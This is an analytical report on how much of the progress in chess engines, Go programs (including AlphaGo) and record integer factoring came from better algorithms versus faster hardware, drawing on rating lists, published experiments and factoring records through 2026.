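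Later evidence suggested that clock speed has a smaller effect. In 2008 SSDF moved to computers with twice the clock speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and its average engine gained 120 points. From CCRL's ratings, Grace estimated that each doubling of processors is worth 30 to 60 points and the 64-bit system about 30. That leaves 0 to 30 points for doubling the clock speed. Grace called this close to the folklore on chess forums, which was 60 points for doubling the speed and 40 for doubling the processors, although 60 is at least twice any value in Grace's range for speed.

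If hardware speed doubles every eighteen months, a gain of 60 points per doubling would account for four fifths of the fifty points a year. A gain of 30 points would account for two fifths, and a gain of zero would account for none. Hardware would account for half if each doubling added about 38 points. That figure is within the range, but no measurement specifically supports it, so "about half" was only a reasonable guess.

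SSDF's history allows another rough estimate of hardware's contribution. From 2001 to 2007 its top engine always ran on the same model of computer, a 1,200 MHz Athlon, and the top rating rose from 2,709 to 2,935, or 38 points a year from software alone. Between 1984 and 2001, while the machines improved from a 4 MHz chess computer to that Athlon, the rating rose by 63 points a year. The difference of 25 points a year, or 40 percent of the earlier rate, is the estimate for hardware. This assumes that software improved equally fast in both periods, which is doubtful because its progress was uneven even within the later one. The top rating rose by only 99 points in the four years to 2005, and then by 94 in 2006, when the engine Rybka appeared on the list.

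### The jump of 2008

At the end of 2007, the best engine on SSDF's list was Rybka 2.3.1, with 2,935 points. A year later it was Deep Rybka 3, with 3,238. The gain of 303 points equals about six years of normal progress, but Deep Rybka 3 joined the list at the same time as the new computers, so we can't tell from SSDF's ratings alone how much of the gain came from the engine and how much from the hardware.

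The top ratings on CCRL and CEGT jumped at the same time as SSDF's, although neither had changed its hardware. Grace noticed that SSDF's jump was about 120 points larger than theirs, which is how much SSDF's average engine had gained from the new machines. The remaining 180 points or so came from the new version of Rybka and equal three to four years of ordinary progress.

The hardware part of the jump partly reflects when SSDF bought its computers. Processors had kept improving while the association tested on the Athlon, so several years of improvement appeared in the list at once. In *Historic trends in chess AI*, AI Impacts used the same year-end ratings, taken unchecked from Wikipedia, and found that the 2008 rating was four years ahead of a straight-line trend. Without the 120 points for hardware, the lead falls to about two years. AI Impacts looked for discontinuities of at least ten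 years and found none between 1984 and 2018.

After 2008, progress seemed to stop. SSDF's top rating was 3,238 at the end of 2008 and 3,221 at the end of 2012. Grace saw the same pattern on the other lists, though changes in method had affected their ratings. On CEGT's list, for example, the ratings of all the top engines fell by around 200 points at the start of 2012. The drop cannot mean that the top engines had become weaker, since the engines of 2011 were still available.

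The pause was probably less complete than it looked. The best engine of early 2013 was Houdini, which SSDF did not test, according to a commenter in the forum thread *In case you missed it*. CCRL did test it, and its fast-game list for March 2013, posted by Hair (2013) in *Merger of the Also-Rans and CCRL 40/4*, had Houdini 3 first with 3,320 points, 96 more than Critter 1.6a in second place. On the fast-game list of CCRL (2026), Critter is 20 points above Rybka 4.1, a successor of Rybka 3. Adding the two differences puts Houdini 3 more than 100 points above Rybka 4.1. Combining lists this way is crude, but it suggests that the best engines did improve after 2008, at perhaps half the usual pace.

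Many people in computer chess believed that open-source engines had sped up progress by spreading good ideas, and Houdini's author credited two of them, Stockfish and Ippolit, with much of Houdini's strength. Grace replied that the ratings showed no recent burst of progress for sharing to explain. That conclusion, drawn from the flat years, now looks premature, because Stockfish itself went on to lead CCRL's list. Stockfish's developers also left a rare record of the research effort behind a gain. For version 15, they tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept the best 200, using computer time donated by contributors, whose machines had played roughly a billion games in a year. In the developers' own tests, Stockfish 15 was 36 points stronger than version 14, so the average accepted change added about 0.2 points.

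### Did fifty points a year continue?

A gain of fifty points a year from 2013 to the end of 2026 would total about 650 points. Grace did not forecast this, but it is the obvious way to extend the trend.

| List | Best or leading engine at the start | At the end | Gain | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCRL, fast games | Houdini 3, four cores, March 2013: 3,320 | Stockfish 17.1, eight cores, May 2026: 3,792 | 472 | 36 |
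| CCRL, longer games, one core | Stockfish 4 (2013): 3,119 | Stockfish 15 (2022): 3,528 | 409 | 47 |
| CCRL, longer games, four cores | Stockfish 4 (2013): 3,202 | Stockfish 15 (2022): 3,540 | 338 | 39 |
| SSDF | Komodo 5.1, end of 2013: 3,241 | Leela Chess Zero 0.29, end of 2023: 3,586 | 345 | 35 |

Over roughly its first thirteen years, the trend implied a gain of about 655 points on the fast-game list, but the top rating rose by 472. Stockfish 18 does not close the gap. The forum post *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* puts it only 28 points above version 17.1 on another list of short games. CCRL began testing version 19 in September 2026.

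The scales of 2013 and 2026 may not match exactly, since CCRL has replaced its reference machine and shortened the games. Critter 1.6a had 3,224 points in 2013 and has 3,232 now, so the scale has probably not moved far, though this is only one engine. The two rows for longer games avoid this problem, because Banks took both ratings from a single list calculated in May 2022. But they use Stockfish 4, which was not the best engine of its day, so some of Stockfish's later gain was catching up with better engines.

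CCRL tests engines on nearly constant hardware, so if half of the old gain of fifty Elo points a year came from hardware, its ratings should have risen by only 25 points a year. They rose by more than that in every row, though by less than fifty. Software has therefore improved faster, in Elo points, than Grace's split implied.

SSDF's list does count hardware, yet its gain of 345 points in ten years is well below the expected 500. Faster computers seem to have added very little. *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31* (Sandin, 2023), the last SSDF list, gives ratings for five engine versions on both the computer adopted in 2008 and the one adopted in 2017. The newer machine has twice as many cores and a 50% faster clock. It added 79 points to the rating of one version of Arasan and only 28 to that of one version of The Baron. The average gain over the five versions was 54 points, or six points a year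 over nine years. The margins of error are large, about 35 points on most of the ratings, but the true average is very unlikely to be anywhere near the 225 points that Grace's split implies.

SSDF ratings also drift. *The SSDF Rating List 2020-07-11* (2020) rates Stockfish 11 at 3,558, but by the end of 2023 the same engine on the same machine was rated 3,529. That 29-point drop is within the margin of error of the earlier rating, which came from only 330 games.

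### Too many draws

Draws are a more serious problem for the extrapolation. Suppose two engines draw 90 percent of their games and the stronger one wins all the rest. It scores 55 percent, which the Elo formula converts to a lead of 35 points, the largest possible at that draw rate. If they draw 75 percent of their games, the limit is 89 points.

Top engines now draw most of their games, which narrows the rating gaps between them. On the CCRL fast-game list, Stockfish 17.1 drew 75 percent of its games and a newer rival, Reckless 0.9.0, drew 90 percent, compared with 43 percent for Rybka 4.1 against opponents of its own strength. More thinking time and more cores narrow the gaps further. In Banks's list, Stockfish 15 was 31 points above version 14 on one core, close to the 36 points in the developers' own tests, but only 1 point above it on four cores.

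Larry Kaufman, a developer of the engine Komodo, replied to Banks that a game between top engines with normal openings and four or more cores was "almost a certain draw". He thought further gains by this measure were almost impossible and proposed discussing other ways to calculate ratings. But Uri Blass, another forum member, argued that Stockfish could gain another 60 points if its developers taught it to set traps for weaker opponents, since it did not take risks to beat them.

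One alternative is to ignore draws. In the forum thread *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, Ed Schröder, the author of the engine Rebel, posted ratings calculated this way. Stockfish 13 won 1,157 of its 1,203 decisive games and was rated almost 700 points above its average opponent, compared with 146 points on CCRL's ordinary list. The opponents were not the same, so the two figures do not measure the compression precisely, but the choice of method can make a difference of hundreds of points. The missing 150 to 200 points in the extrapolation could be due to a real slowdown or to counting draws.

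### Neural networks

Traditional engines judge a position with rules that programmers write and tune, for things like material and king safety, while neural networks learn to judge positions from examples. Giraffe, written by Matthew Lai in 2015, was an early attempt to use deep learning this way. It reached about the level of an international master, many hundreds of rating points below the best engines.

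AlphaZero, from the AI company DeepMind, did much better in 2017. It learned chess entirely by playing against itself, and in a 100-game match against Stockfish 8 it won 28 games and drew 72. That score of 64 percent corresponds to a 100-point Elo lead, or about two years of progress at the old rate. The match was not a same-machine test, because AlphaZero ran on chips made for neural networks while Stockfish ran on ordinary processors. DeepMind never released the engine, so the rating lists have no entry for it. Stockfish was also still improving without a neural network. On CCRL's list of longer games, Stockfish 11 is 131 points above version 8 on one core.

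Volunteers rebuilt AlphaZero's method as an open-source engine, Leela Chess Zero, which normally runs on a graphics card. It took first place on SSDF's list, and *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-05* (2022) lists a new version in the lead with 3,591 points, 15 more than Stockfish 13. By the end of 2023 that version had fallen to 3,569, and the latest one was four points ahead of Stockfish 16. On CCRL's fast-game list, Leela Chess Zero runs on an older graphics card and is 89 points below Stockfish 17.1. There is no fair way to equate a graphics card with an ordinary processor, so neither list's gap between the engines measures software alone.

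Stockfish provides the cleanest measurement of the effect of adding a neural network. In 2020 its developers added a small network, called NNUE, that runs on an ordinary processor. It is fast because only a piece or two moves between positions, so most of the calculation can be reused. On CCRL's list of longer games, Stockfish 12, the first version with the network, gained 42 points over Stockfish 11 on one core and 37 on four. On SSDF's list it gained 18. Earlier versions had made larger gains without a network, such as the 64 points on one core between versions 8 and 9. On these lists the network was an ordinary improvement, though the high draw rate may hide part of its benefit.

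Deep learning did not produce a jump in the chess record. AI Impacts' study ends in 2018, before networks reached the top of SSDF's list, but its finding also holds for the later years. The largest annual rise after 2008 was 96 points in 2018, when Stockfish 9 took the lead with a traditional evaluation. A jump equal to ten years of progress would have required more than 500 points.

### Old engines on new machines

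Another measure of progress is how much extra computing a weaker engine needs to match a stronger one. Draws limit how far one engine can lead another, but this does not affect the measure because the engines end up equal. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, recommended making the comparison in both directions, with a new engine on an old computer and an old engine on a new one. Developers design engines for the computers of their day, so the two directions can give different answers, as they did for SAT solvers.

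*Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) tested how well a new engine played with old computing power. It limited the number of positions Stockfish 8 could examine, and rated the engine in games against faster copies of itself and against older engines. Stockfish 8's rating fell to 2,850, the level of world champion Garry Kasparov, at about the speed of a 100 MHz home computer from 1994. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, used 30 processors and 480 special chess chips. The follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), reported that the engine still played at around 3,000 with the computing power of a typical 1997 home computer.

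The author estimates that better algorithms had the same effect as 100 to 1,000 times more computing. But the engine never ran on a machine from the 1990s. The test kept a modern amount of memory, and the conversion from processor speed to calendar year could be off by two years. In the same test, Leela Chess Zero needed about twice as much computing as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000, so part of the value of neural networks depends on having modern hardware to run them.

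The reverse experiment, running an old engine on new hardware, is harder. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), by the same author, matched Rebel 6.0, a 1990s engine, against a then-current Stockfish on a modern computer. Stockfish won all of the first thousand games. A rating difference can't be calculated from that result, because the Elo formula requires the weaker side to get at least a draw.

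The author then looked at a shorter period, comparing Stockfish 3 (2013) with Stockfish 13 (2021). Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computing to play evenly with Stockfish 13, which is five doublings in eight years, or one every 19 months. Over the same period, a good home computer became about eight times faster at running Stockfish, which is three doublings. That speedup raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 points. This is half of the 379-point gap between the two versions on CCRL's list, and 30 percent of the 631-point gap in Stockfish's own tests, where differences are larger because versions of the same engine play each other. The author concluded that algorithms accounted for 50 to 70 percent of the progress and hardware for the rest.

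The games lasted 30 seconds or less and were played in matches of about a hundred games. The author expected the result to hold for longer games, but SSDF's ratings cast doubt on that. In the short games, each doubling of speed added 63 points. SSDF plays at tournament pace, and its 2017 computer, with at least three times the nominal computing power of the one before, added only 54 points in total, or no more than about 34 per doubling. An engine that already has minutes for each move gains less from a faster machine, so hardware's share of progress in chess depends partly on how long the games last.

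## Go: server ranks and matches against people

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Amateur ranks climb from about 30 kyu, for beginners, to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan to 7 dan or higher. Professionals have their own scale, from 1 to 9 dan. When the players are unequal, the weaker one starts with extra stones, about one for each amateur rank between them. If a program starts with nine extra stones and beats a strong player, the result gives a rough idea of the program's rank, even if it would lose every game without them.

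The evidence on Go programs comes largely from games against people, unlike the chess rating lists. People's overall skill changes slowly, so the scale is less likely to drift. But there are far fewer games, and people learn how to beat a particular program.

### One stone a year

Grace based the figure of one stone a year on several records. The earliest record of actual games comes from the Ing challenges, which Nick Wedd's website computer-go.info describes in detail. A Taiwanese foundation held a yearly computer tournament until 2000, and the winning program could play three young Go players, usually trainee professionals. If it won two of the three games, it took a prize, and the next prize required a smaller handicap. Goliath won with a 17-stone handicap in 1991. HandTalk won with 15 and 13 stones in 1995, and with 11 in 1997. The tournament winners from 1998 to 2000 each played with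 nine stones and lost every game.

The record improved by an average of exactly one stone a year from 1991 to 1997, but by two thirds of a stone a year from 1991 to 2000. The steps were uneven partly because the prizes were two stones apart and partly because the opponents varied. HandTalk improved the record by four stones in one day against youth champions aged nine and ten.

The result also depends on how well the person knows the program. HandTalk's win in 1997 put it at about 6 kyu. A year later Jean-loup Gailly, a 5-kyu amateur who had spent many games looking for its weaknesses, gave it 17 stones and won, which would put it at about 22 kyu. Gailly played the commercial version, which may have been weaker than the one that won the prize, but it is very unlikely that it was sixteen ranks weaker.

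Later records come from KGS, an online server that ranks programs by their games against ordinary users. The program Zen19 climbed by close to one dan a year there between 2009 and 2013. Grace also collected the ranks of programs that entered KGS tournaments from 2005 onwards, and checked them against a list on Sensei's Library, a Go wiki, of programs that had held a rank for at least twenty games in a row. All three sources suggest a gain of about one stone a year, but they mostly describe the same programs on the same server, so they provide little independent confirmation of each other.

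For the 1980s, Grace had only informed guesses from Sensei's Library and from David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go. Fotland warned that the data from before KGS were poor, because programs seldom played in human tournaments and so had no ratings.

None of these records controlled for hardware. Grace found no readily available data on the computers used in the Ing challenges. Programmers on KGS could use any machine and tended to use better ones for important tournaments. Hardware varied even more in the exhibition matches. In August 2008 MoGo beat an 8-dan professional with a nine-stone handicap, running on a supercomputer with 3,200 processor cores. In March 2012 Zen beat Masaki Takemiya, a 9-dan professional, with only a four-stone handicap, running on four PCs with a total of 22 cores. Single games are weak evidence, but most of the improvement over those years must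 have come from better software.

### What a faster computer was worth

Chess-style search worked badly in Go because a position has about 250 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess, and nobody had found a good way to judge who was ahead. Searching a little deeper on a faster computer therefore didn't help much. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, extra processing power had little effect on Go programs from about 2000 to 2006. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* describes the best algorithms of that time as scaling badly, if at all.

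Monte Carlo tree search changed this in 2006. To judge a position, the program plays it out to the end many times with quick, partly random moves and counts how often each side wins. It runs more of these simulated games on the moves that have done best so far. More simulations give better estimates, so a faster computer makes the program stronger.

Grace reprinted two experiments that measured how much Go programs improved with more computation. In *PACHI*, Baudiš and Gailly (2012) varied the number of games their open-source program could simulate for each move (Gailly had earlier beaten HandTalk). A 2008 project did the same with MoGo, then one of the best programs, and the much weaker FatMan. In both experiments, each doubling of computation added around 100 Elo points, with smaller gains at higher levels. At that rate, a program should win about 65 percent of its games against a copy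 of itself with half the computing power. Clusters of separate computers gained less from each doubling than a single machine did.

The 2008 project also gives a rough comparison of software. To make the two programs about equally strong, the experimenters let MoGo simulate 64 games per move and FatMan 1,024. MoGo's better choice of moves was worth four doublings of computation, if a simulated game took both programs the same time.

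Grace judged these results consistent with hardware supplying about half of the progress in Go, which looks too high. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced DeepMind's AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional without a handicap, puts one amateur dan on KGS at about 230 Elo points. Half of a yearly gain of one stone, or one dan, would then be 115 points, which takes more than one doubling of computing every year. If computers double in speed every eighteen months, hardware adds about 67 points a year, or 29 percent of the total. Programmers who moved from a PC to a cluster gained more than that from hardware. The experiments all used Monte Carlo programs, so their results can't be applied to the years before 2006, when faster machines made little difference.

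### When an even game was due

In March 2013 Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida, a 9-dan professional, with four handicap stones. At an improvement of one stone a year, a program should have beaten such a player without a handicap around March 2017. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional and the European champion, by five games to none in October 2015. In March 2016, a year earlier than projected, it beat Lee Sedol, a 9-dan professional and one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

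The answer changes with the starting point, because programs were still winning with four stones two years later.

| Starting point | Even game with a 9-dan professional | How early AlphaGo beat Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Zen wins with four stones, March 2012 | March 2016 | On time |
| Crazy Stone wins with four stones, March 2013 | March 2017 | One year |
| Crazy Stone wins with four stones, March 2014 | March 2018 | Two years |
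| DolBaram wins with four stones, March 2015 | March 2019 | Three years |
| Rémi Coulom's guess, 2014 | About 2024 | About eight years |

The last row is Coulom's own estimate, not an extrapolation. Alan Levinovitz interviewed Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, for a Wired article that the American Go E-Journal (2014) summarized. Asked when a machine would win without a handicap, Coulom said it might take ten years, but added that he did not like to make predictions. Applying Grace's trend to Crazy Stone's latest win would have given an estimate of four years.

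All the extrapolated dates depend on how we interpret a handicap win. computer-go.info counts a four-stone handicap as worth only three and a half stones, which makes each date six months earlier. The choice of opponents has the opposite effect. Takemiya and Ishida were in their sixties and past their best, so a program that could beat them with four stones probably needed more than four against Lee. The British Go Association also notes that it's unclear how seriously professionals took these exhibitions. Ishida lost to Crazy Stone but beat Zen at the same handicap. Some wins also look more impressive in summaries than they were. The association's history says Zen beat a "top professional" with three stones in June 2013, which would move the date of an even game up to 2016, but computer-go.info identifies the opponent only as a 9-dan player on an online server.

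Matches against amateurs played without handicaps suggest that progress slowed after 2012. John Tromp, a 2-dan amateur, beat The Many Faces of Go 4–0 at the end of 2010 but lost 3–1 to Zen in January 2012. Franz-Josef Dickhut, a 6-dan amateur, beat Crazy Stone 3–1 in 2014 and Zen by the same score in 2015. Server ranks also suggest a slowdown. Zen reached 6 dan on KGS in 2012, in games with fifteen seconds per move, and 6 dan was still its best rank in the table in Silver and colleagues' 2016 paper.

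By 2015 the trend line was already above the strength of actual programs. Computer-go.info's conversion puts Fan Hui's professional rank between 6 and 7 dan amateur, and a line drawn from Crazy Stone's win over Ishida passes that level in mid-2014. AlphaGo's first victory, over Fan Hui, came later than the trend line implied, but it was a large jump from Zen, which lost to Dickhut in the same month.

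### How much of AlphaGo was hardware

AlphaGo still used Monte Carlo tree search, but two neural networks guided it. The policy network proposed promising moves, so the program spent less time on bad ones. The value network estimated who would win from a given position. AlphaGo averaged that estimate with the result of one quick simulated game, then used the average to update its ratings of the moves that led to the position.

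Silver and colleagues first trained the policy network to predict strong players' moves, using about 30 million positions from KGS. It predicted 57 percent of the moves correctly, compared with 44 percent for the best earlier result from another group. They then improved a copy of the network by having it play earlier versions of itself, and used that copy's games to train the value network.

In DeepMind's own tournament, AlphaGo on a single machine won 494 of 495 games against other programs. That score converts directly to a lead of about 1,080 Elo points. If each doubling of computing adds 100 points, a program would need nearly eleven doublings, or about 1,750 times as much computing, to gain as much from hardware alone.

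But the 495 games include easy wins over old and weak programs such as GnuGo. The ratings Silver and colleagues calculated from the whole tournament are a better guide. AlphaGo was rated 2,890 and Crazy Stone, the best of the others, 1,929. The gap of 961 points, or about four amateur dan, is still equivalent to almost ten doublings. At one doubling every eighteen months, hardware would take more than fourteen years to close it, and longer if the gains per doubling shrink.

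The handicap games support this estimate. AlphaGo gave Crazy Stone four stones and still won 77 percent of the games. Under the tournament's rules, four stones were worth three free moves, or about three ranks. A 77 percent score is worth almost one more rank, so the gap is again about four ranks.

AlphaGo used 48 processors and 8 graphics processors (GPUs), while Crazy Stone used 32 processors and no GPUs. If each GPU did the work of a hundred ordinary processors, which is a generous assumption, AlphaGo had about 26 times as much computing power. That is less than five doublings and explains about half of the gap. Even this may overstate the contribution of hardware, because Silver and colleagues gave each program a machine of the same specification and let it use as much of the machine as its software could. AlphaGo's ability to use GPUs was therefore itself an advance in software.

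Tests with parts of AlphaGo switched off support the same conclusion. On the same 48 processors but with neither network, its rating was only 1,457, far below Crazy Stone's. Adding the policy network raised the rating to 2,416, and adding the value network as well raised it to 2,890.

The networks, however, were of limited use without enough hardware to run them. In a faster tournament, with two seconds per move, AlphaGo was rated 2,181 with one GPU and 2,738 with two. With one GPU, it would have been about one dan stronger than Crazy Stone, which is an ordinary year's progress. As with SAT solvers, much of the improvement appeared only when new software ran on new machines.

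The version that played Fan Hui ran on many machines, with 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs. It had more than twenty times the hardware of the single-machine version and was rated 250 points higher, at 3,140, a gain of about 55 points per doubling. The extra hardware accounted for only a fifth of its lead over Crazy Stone, but it mattered against Fan, whose rating of 2,908 was almost the same as single-machine AlphaGo's. The larger version won eight of its ten games against him, counting five informal ones, as a lead of about 230 points would predict.

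Grace's method of subtraction also leaves out the computing used for training, because it counts only the hardware used during a game. The networks took about four weeks to train on 50 GPUs. Doubling Crazy Stone's playing hardware many times would not have produced anything like them.

### Brundage, Yudkowsky and the trend

Miles Brundage, a researcher who studied AI progress and policy, argued between the two matches that people should be somewhat less impressed by the sudden gain once they allowed for hardware, data and effort. No earlier Go program was reported to have used as much computing power as the largest version of AlphaGo. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, while most rival programs were written by one or two programmers or a university group. It also trained AlphaGo's networks on a large collection of expert games. Brundage thought AlphaGo might have been a few years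 ahead of the reported trend, but that people should have expected some improvement beyond the trend from a large new investment.

Brundage granted that the win had surprised some experts, but disputed that all experts had thought it was far off. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, author of the Go program Aya, had extrapolated the trend and predicted superhuman play in four years, only one year too early. Early in 2015 Michael Bowling, an expert on game-playing AI, told Brundage that it would take five years at most. Facebook's DarkForest and an experimental version of Zen were already improving quickly with neural networks before DeepMind announced its result.

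Brundage thought AlphaGo had probably improved on earlier programs running on equivalent hardware, but found it unclear by how much. The single-machine results suggest that the gain was large. Brundage's case is strongest on effort. Grace had assumed that research effort stays roughly stable over a few years, which stopped being true in Go when DeepMind joined in. But effort and data don't rule out better algorithms as an explanation, since effort is how people get better algorithms.

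Yudkowsky, by contrast, wrote on the day of the announcement in January 2016 that AlphaGo had broken the trend in computer Go by at least a decade. He took this as evidence that new ideas can produce sudden gains in ability. In a later passage, quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, he argued that AlphaGo contained very little new technology compared with earlier AI and still broke the trend. On this view, performance can jump even when inventions arrive steadily.

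The ten-year figure seems to come from the AlphaGo paper, which bases it on what people believed rather than on a trend. Silver and colleagues wrote that people had thought AlphaGo's feat was at least ten years away, and cited three works, from 2000, 2002 and 2014. The first two are not evidence that the feat was a surprise, because it came more than ten years after them. The third is the Wired article with Coulom's guess.

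Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano argued about the size of the jump again in September 2021, in a discussion published by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. Christiano started from Grace's trend. He said that programs had been at 4 or 5 dan in 2012, and that the AlphaGo that beat Fan about four years later was four or five stones stronger, with one stone of that due to more computing during play. This is roughly a stone a year. Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen the unit in hindsight because it made events seem predictable. He also doubted that the 2012 programs were that strong outside unusual conditions such as fast games. There is some support for that doubt, since Zen's 6-dan rank came from fifteen-second games. Christiano replied that he meant a fixed number of Elo points, and that the graph he was using predated AlphaGo.

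But Christiano also thought that the first AlphaGo was the wrong version to judge, because it was a prototype that was still improving fast. DeepMind's best system of 2017 was about 3,200 Elo points above the programs of 2012. At 200 points a year, that gain would have taken sixteen years instead of five. After allowing for faster hardware and for the tendency of self-play to exaggerate rating differences, Christiano's best guess was that the 2017 system was ten years ahead of the trend.

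Yudkowsky's decade was therefore too long for the program that beat Fan, but about right for its successor less than two years after the announcement. The trend's forecast of when a program would match the best human players was accurate to within about three years, but it did not indicate how quickly programs would then far surpass them.

### Stronger play from less computing

Other programs followed quickly after DeepMind published its method. Zen beat a 9-dan professional with a three-stone handicap in March 2016 and another with a two-stone handicap in July. Late that year, running on a single computer with 44 processor cores and four GPUs, it won one of three even games against Chikun Cho, also 9 dan. Zen, an established program, thus reached the level of Grace's trend at about the time implied by Crazy Stone's 2013 win, though it needed deep learning to do so.

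Later versions of AlphaGo needed much less hardware. The version that beat Lee ran on 48 TPUs, chips that Google designed for neural networks, spread over several machines. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, used four TPUs in one machine and won all 100 games against that version. It had learned from the rules alone, without human games. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that AlphaGo Zero also won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, that May. Both versions ran on four TPUs, so the lead of about 360 Elo points came from software.

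Much of the computing had moved from playing to training. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's more general successor, trained for days on thousands of TPUs. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's open-source version of the method, trained for about two weeks on thousands of GPUs. In 2019 David Wu's program KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo's final network after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. It used about a fiftieth of the computing, which amounts to between five and six doublings in efficiency. The gain came from many improvements to the training method and the network, some of them specific to Go. A graph of playing strength like Grace's would not show this gain, because it reduced the computing needed to reach a strength that ELF OpenGo already had.

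## Evidence without controlled hardware: factoring records and physics simulation

People who set factoring records can use any computers they can get, just as Go programmers on KGS could. Grace had no same-machine tests for factoring or physics simulation. The evidence is a list of record factorizations and some figures from a report that promoted large simulations, so readers have to infer how much software contributed.

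### Why factoring matters

Factoring a whole number means finding the primes that multiply to give it. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in an instant, but there is no publicly known way to recover them from the product in a reasonable time without a large quantum computer. RSA encryption, which dates from 1977, depends on this difference. The owner of an RSA key publishes the product of two primes, and anyone can use it to encrypt a message. Decrypting the message requires the primes, which the owner keeps secret, so anyone who factors the product can read every message encrypted with it. Websites also use RSA to prove their identity. *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm* (Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues, 2020) notes that 90 percent of the website certificates in one large survey had RSA signatures in late 2019.

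From 1991 to 2007, RSA Security ran a contest with cash prizes for factoring products of this kind. The number in each product's name counts either decimal digits or binary digits (bits). RSA-240 has 240 decimal digits, but RSA-768 has 768 bits, or only 232 decimal digits. Keys in current use have at least 2,048 bits, or 617 decimal digits.

### How a sieve works

The fastest known methods factor a number *N* by finding two numbers, *x* and *y*, whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by *N*, rather than by trying primes one at a time. Then *N* divides *x*² − *y*², which equals (*x* − *y*)(*x* + *y*). Unless *N* divides one of the brackets, each bracket shares a factor with *N* that a computer can find quickly.

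When divided by *N* = 1,649, 41² leaves a remainder of 32 and 43² leaves a remainder of 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80², so (41 × 43)² leaves the same remainder as 80². Since 41 × 43 is 1,763, which is 114 more than 1,649, we can use *x* = 114 and *y* = 80. Their difference, 34, shares the factor 17 with 1,649, which is 17 × 97.

For a large *N*, the program has to be more systematic. It keeps only remainders made up entirely of small primes, such as 32 = 2⁵ and 200 = 2³ × 5², each of which gives one "relation". A product of remainders is a square if every prime occurs in it an even number of times, as 2 and 5 do in 32 × 200 (eight times and twice). Once there are more relations than small primes, the product of some combination must be a square, and the program finds that combination by solving an enormous system of equations. The sieve collects relations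 by marking every candidate divisible by 2, then every candidate divisible by 3, and so on, which is much faster than testing the candidates separately.

The number field sieve has set the records for numbers of no special form since the mid-1990s. It starts by choosing two polynomials that suit *N*. Each candidate then produces two numbers, and both must split into small primes. They do so more often than the single remainder in the older quadratic sieve because they are much smaller. For RSA-240, Boudot and colleagues used 76 core-years to choose polynomials, 794 to collect relations and 83 to solve the equations. (A core-year is one processor core working for a year.) They collected almost nine billion relations, a third of them duplicates, and condensed them into a system of 282 million equations.

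### The claim of 5.5 digits a year

Grace took the factoring records from a website and an article by the mathematician Carl Pomerance. They rise from about twenty digits in the 1970s to 222 digits, or by 5.5 digits a year. The 222 looks like a slip, because the record at the time was RSA-768, which has 232 digits. Correcting it would make the rate slightly higher. Grace's summary also applies the rate to "the last two decades", but the calculation covers nearly four.

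The computing used for each record rose about ten-thousand-fold after 1990. That is thirteen doublings in roughly twenty years, or one every eighteen months, so machines getting faster at PCAST's rate could account for the whole increase. The ten-thousand-fold figure is approximate, because computing was measured in instructions for records before 2000 and in processor time for later ones, and Grace had to assume a conversion rate between them.

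Grace would have liked to know how many digits a fixed amount of computing could factor each year, but the records don't show this because the record-setters had no time limit. The alternative was to estimate how fast the computing required should rise with the number of digits and compare that with the computing actually used, but Grace found it hard to settle on a reasonable expectation.

The theory of sieves does provide one. The work that the number field sieve needs to factor *N* grows roughly in proportion to

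exp(1.92 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3)).

Boudot and colleagues warn that this formula is very inaccurate, because it leaves out a correction in the exponent. It works better for comparing numbers of similar size. By the formula, RSA-250 should take 2.7 times as much work as RSA-240. RSA-240 took 953 core-years and RSA-250 took about 2,700 (*RSA-250 Factored*, 2020), or 2.8 times as much.

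Such formulas give a rough estimate of the share that Grace could not isolate. The record in 1990 was a 116-digit number, factored with the quadratic sieve, for which the work grows with exp(√(ln *N* × ln ln *N*)). At that rate, the 232-digit RSA-768 would take about 230 million times as much work. The computing used rose only ten-thousand-fold, so better methods must have reduced the work for RSA-768 by a factor of about 20,000. The gain on a 116-digit number was much smaller, because the number field sieve has little advantage at that size. By the number field sieve's formula, RSA-768 takes 1.3 million times as much work as a 116-digit number, and dividing that by the ten-thousand-fold rise in computing gives a gain of about 130-fold for the smaller number.

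Software therefore contributed between seven and fourteen doublings, compared with thirteen from additional computing. This is very close to Grace's general figure of 50 to 100 percent, but partly by luck, because the formulas could easily be wrong by a factor of ten over such a wide range of sizes.

### The records after 2009

Ten years after RSA-768, the factoring record had reached 240 digits. It would have reached about 287 if it had kept growing by 5.5 digits a year.

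| Date | Number | Digits | Digits expected at 5.5 a year from 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | RSA-768 | 232 | 232 |
| Late 2019 | RSA-240 | 240 | 287 |
| Early 2020 | RSA-250 | 250 | 288 |
| 3 September 2026 | RSA-260 | 260 | 324 |
| 19 September 2026 | RSA-896 | 270 | 324 |

Between 2009 and early 2020, the record grew by less than two digits a year. Staying on the straight line would have required 55 more digits. Each additional digit around 232 digits adds about ten percent to the work, according to the formula for the work required, so 55 more would have multiplied it by about 185. The combined effect of computing power and better methods would have had to double every sixteen months for ten years.

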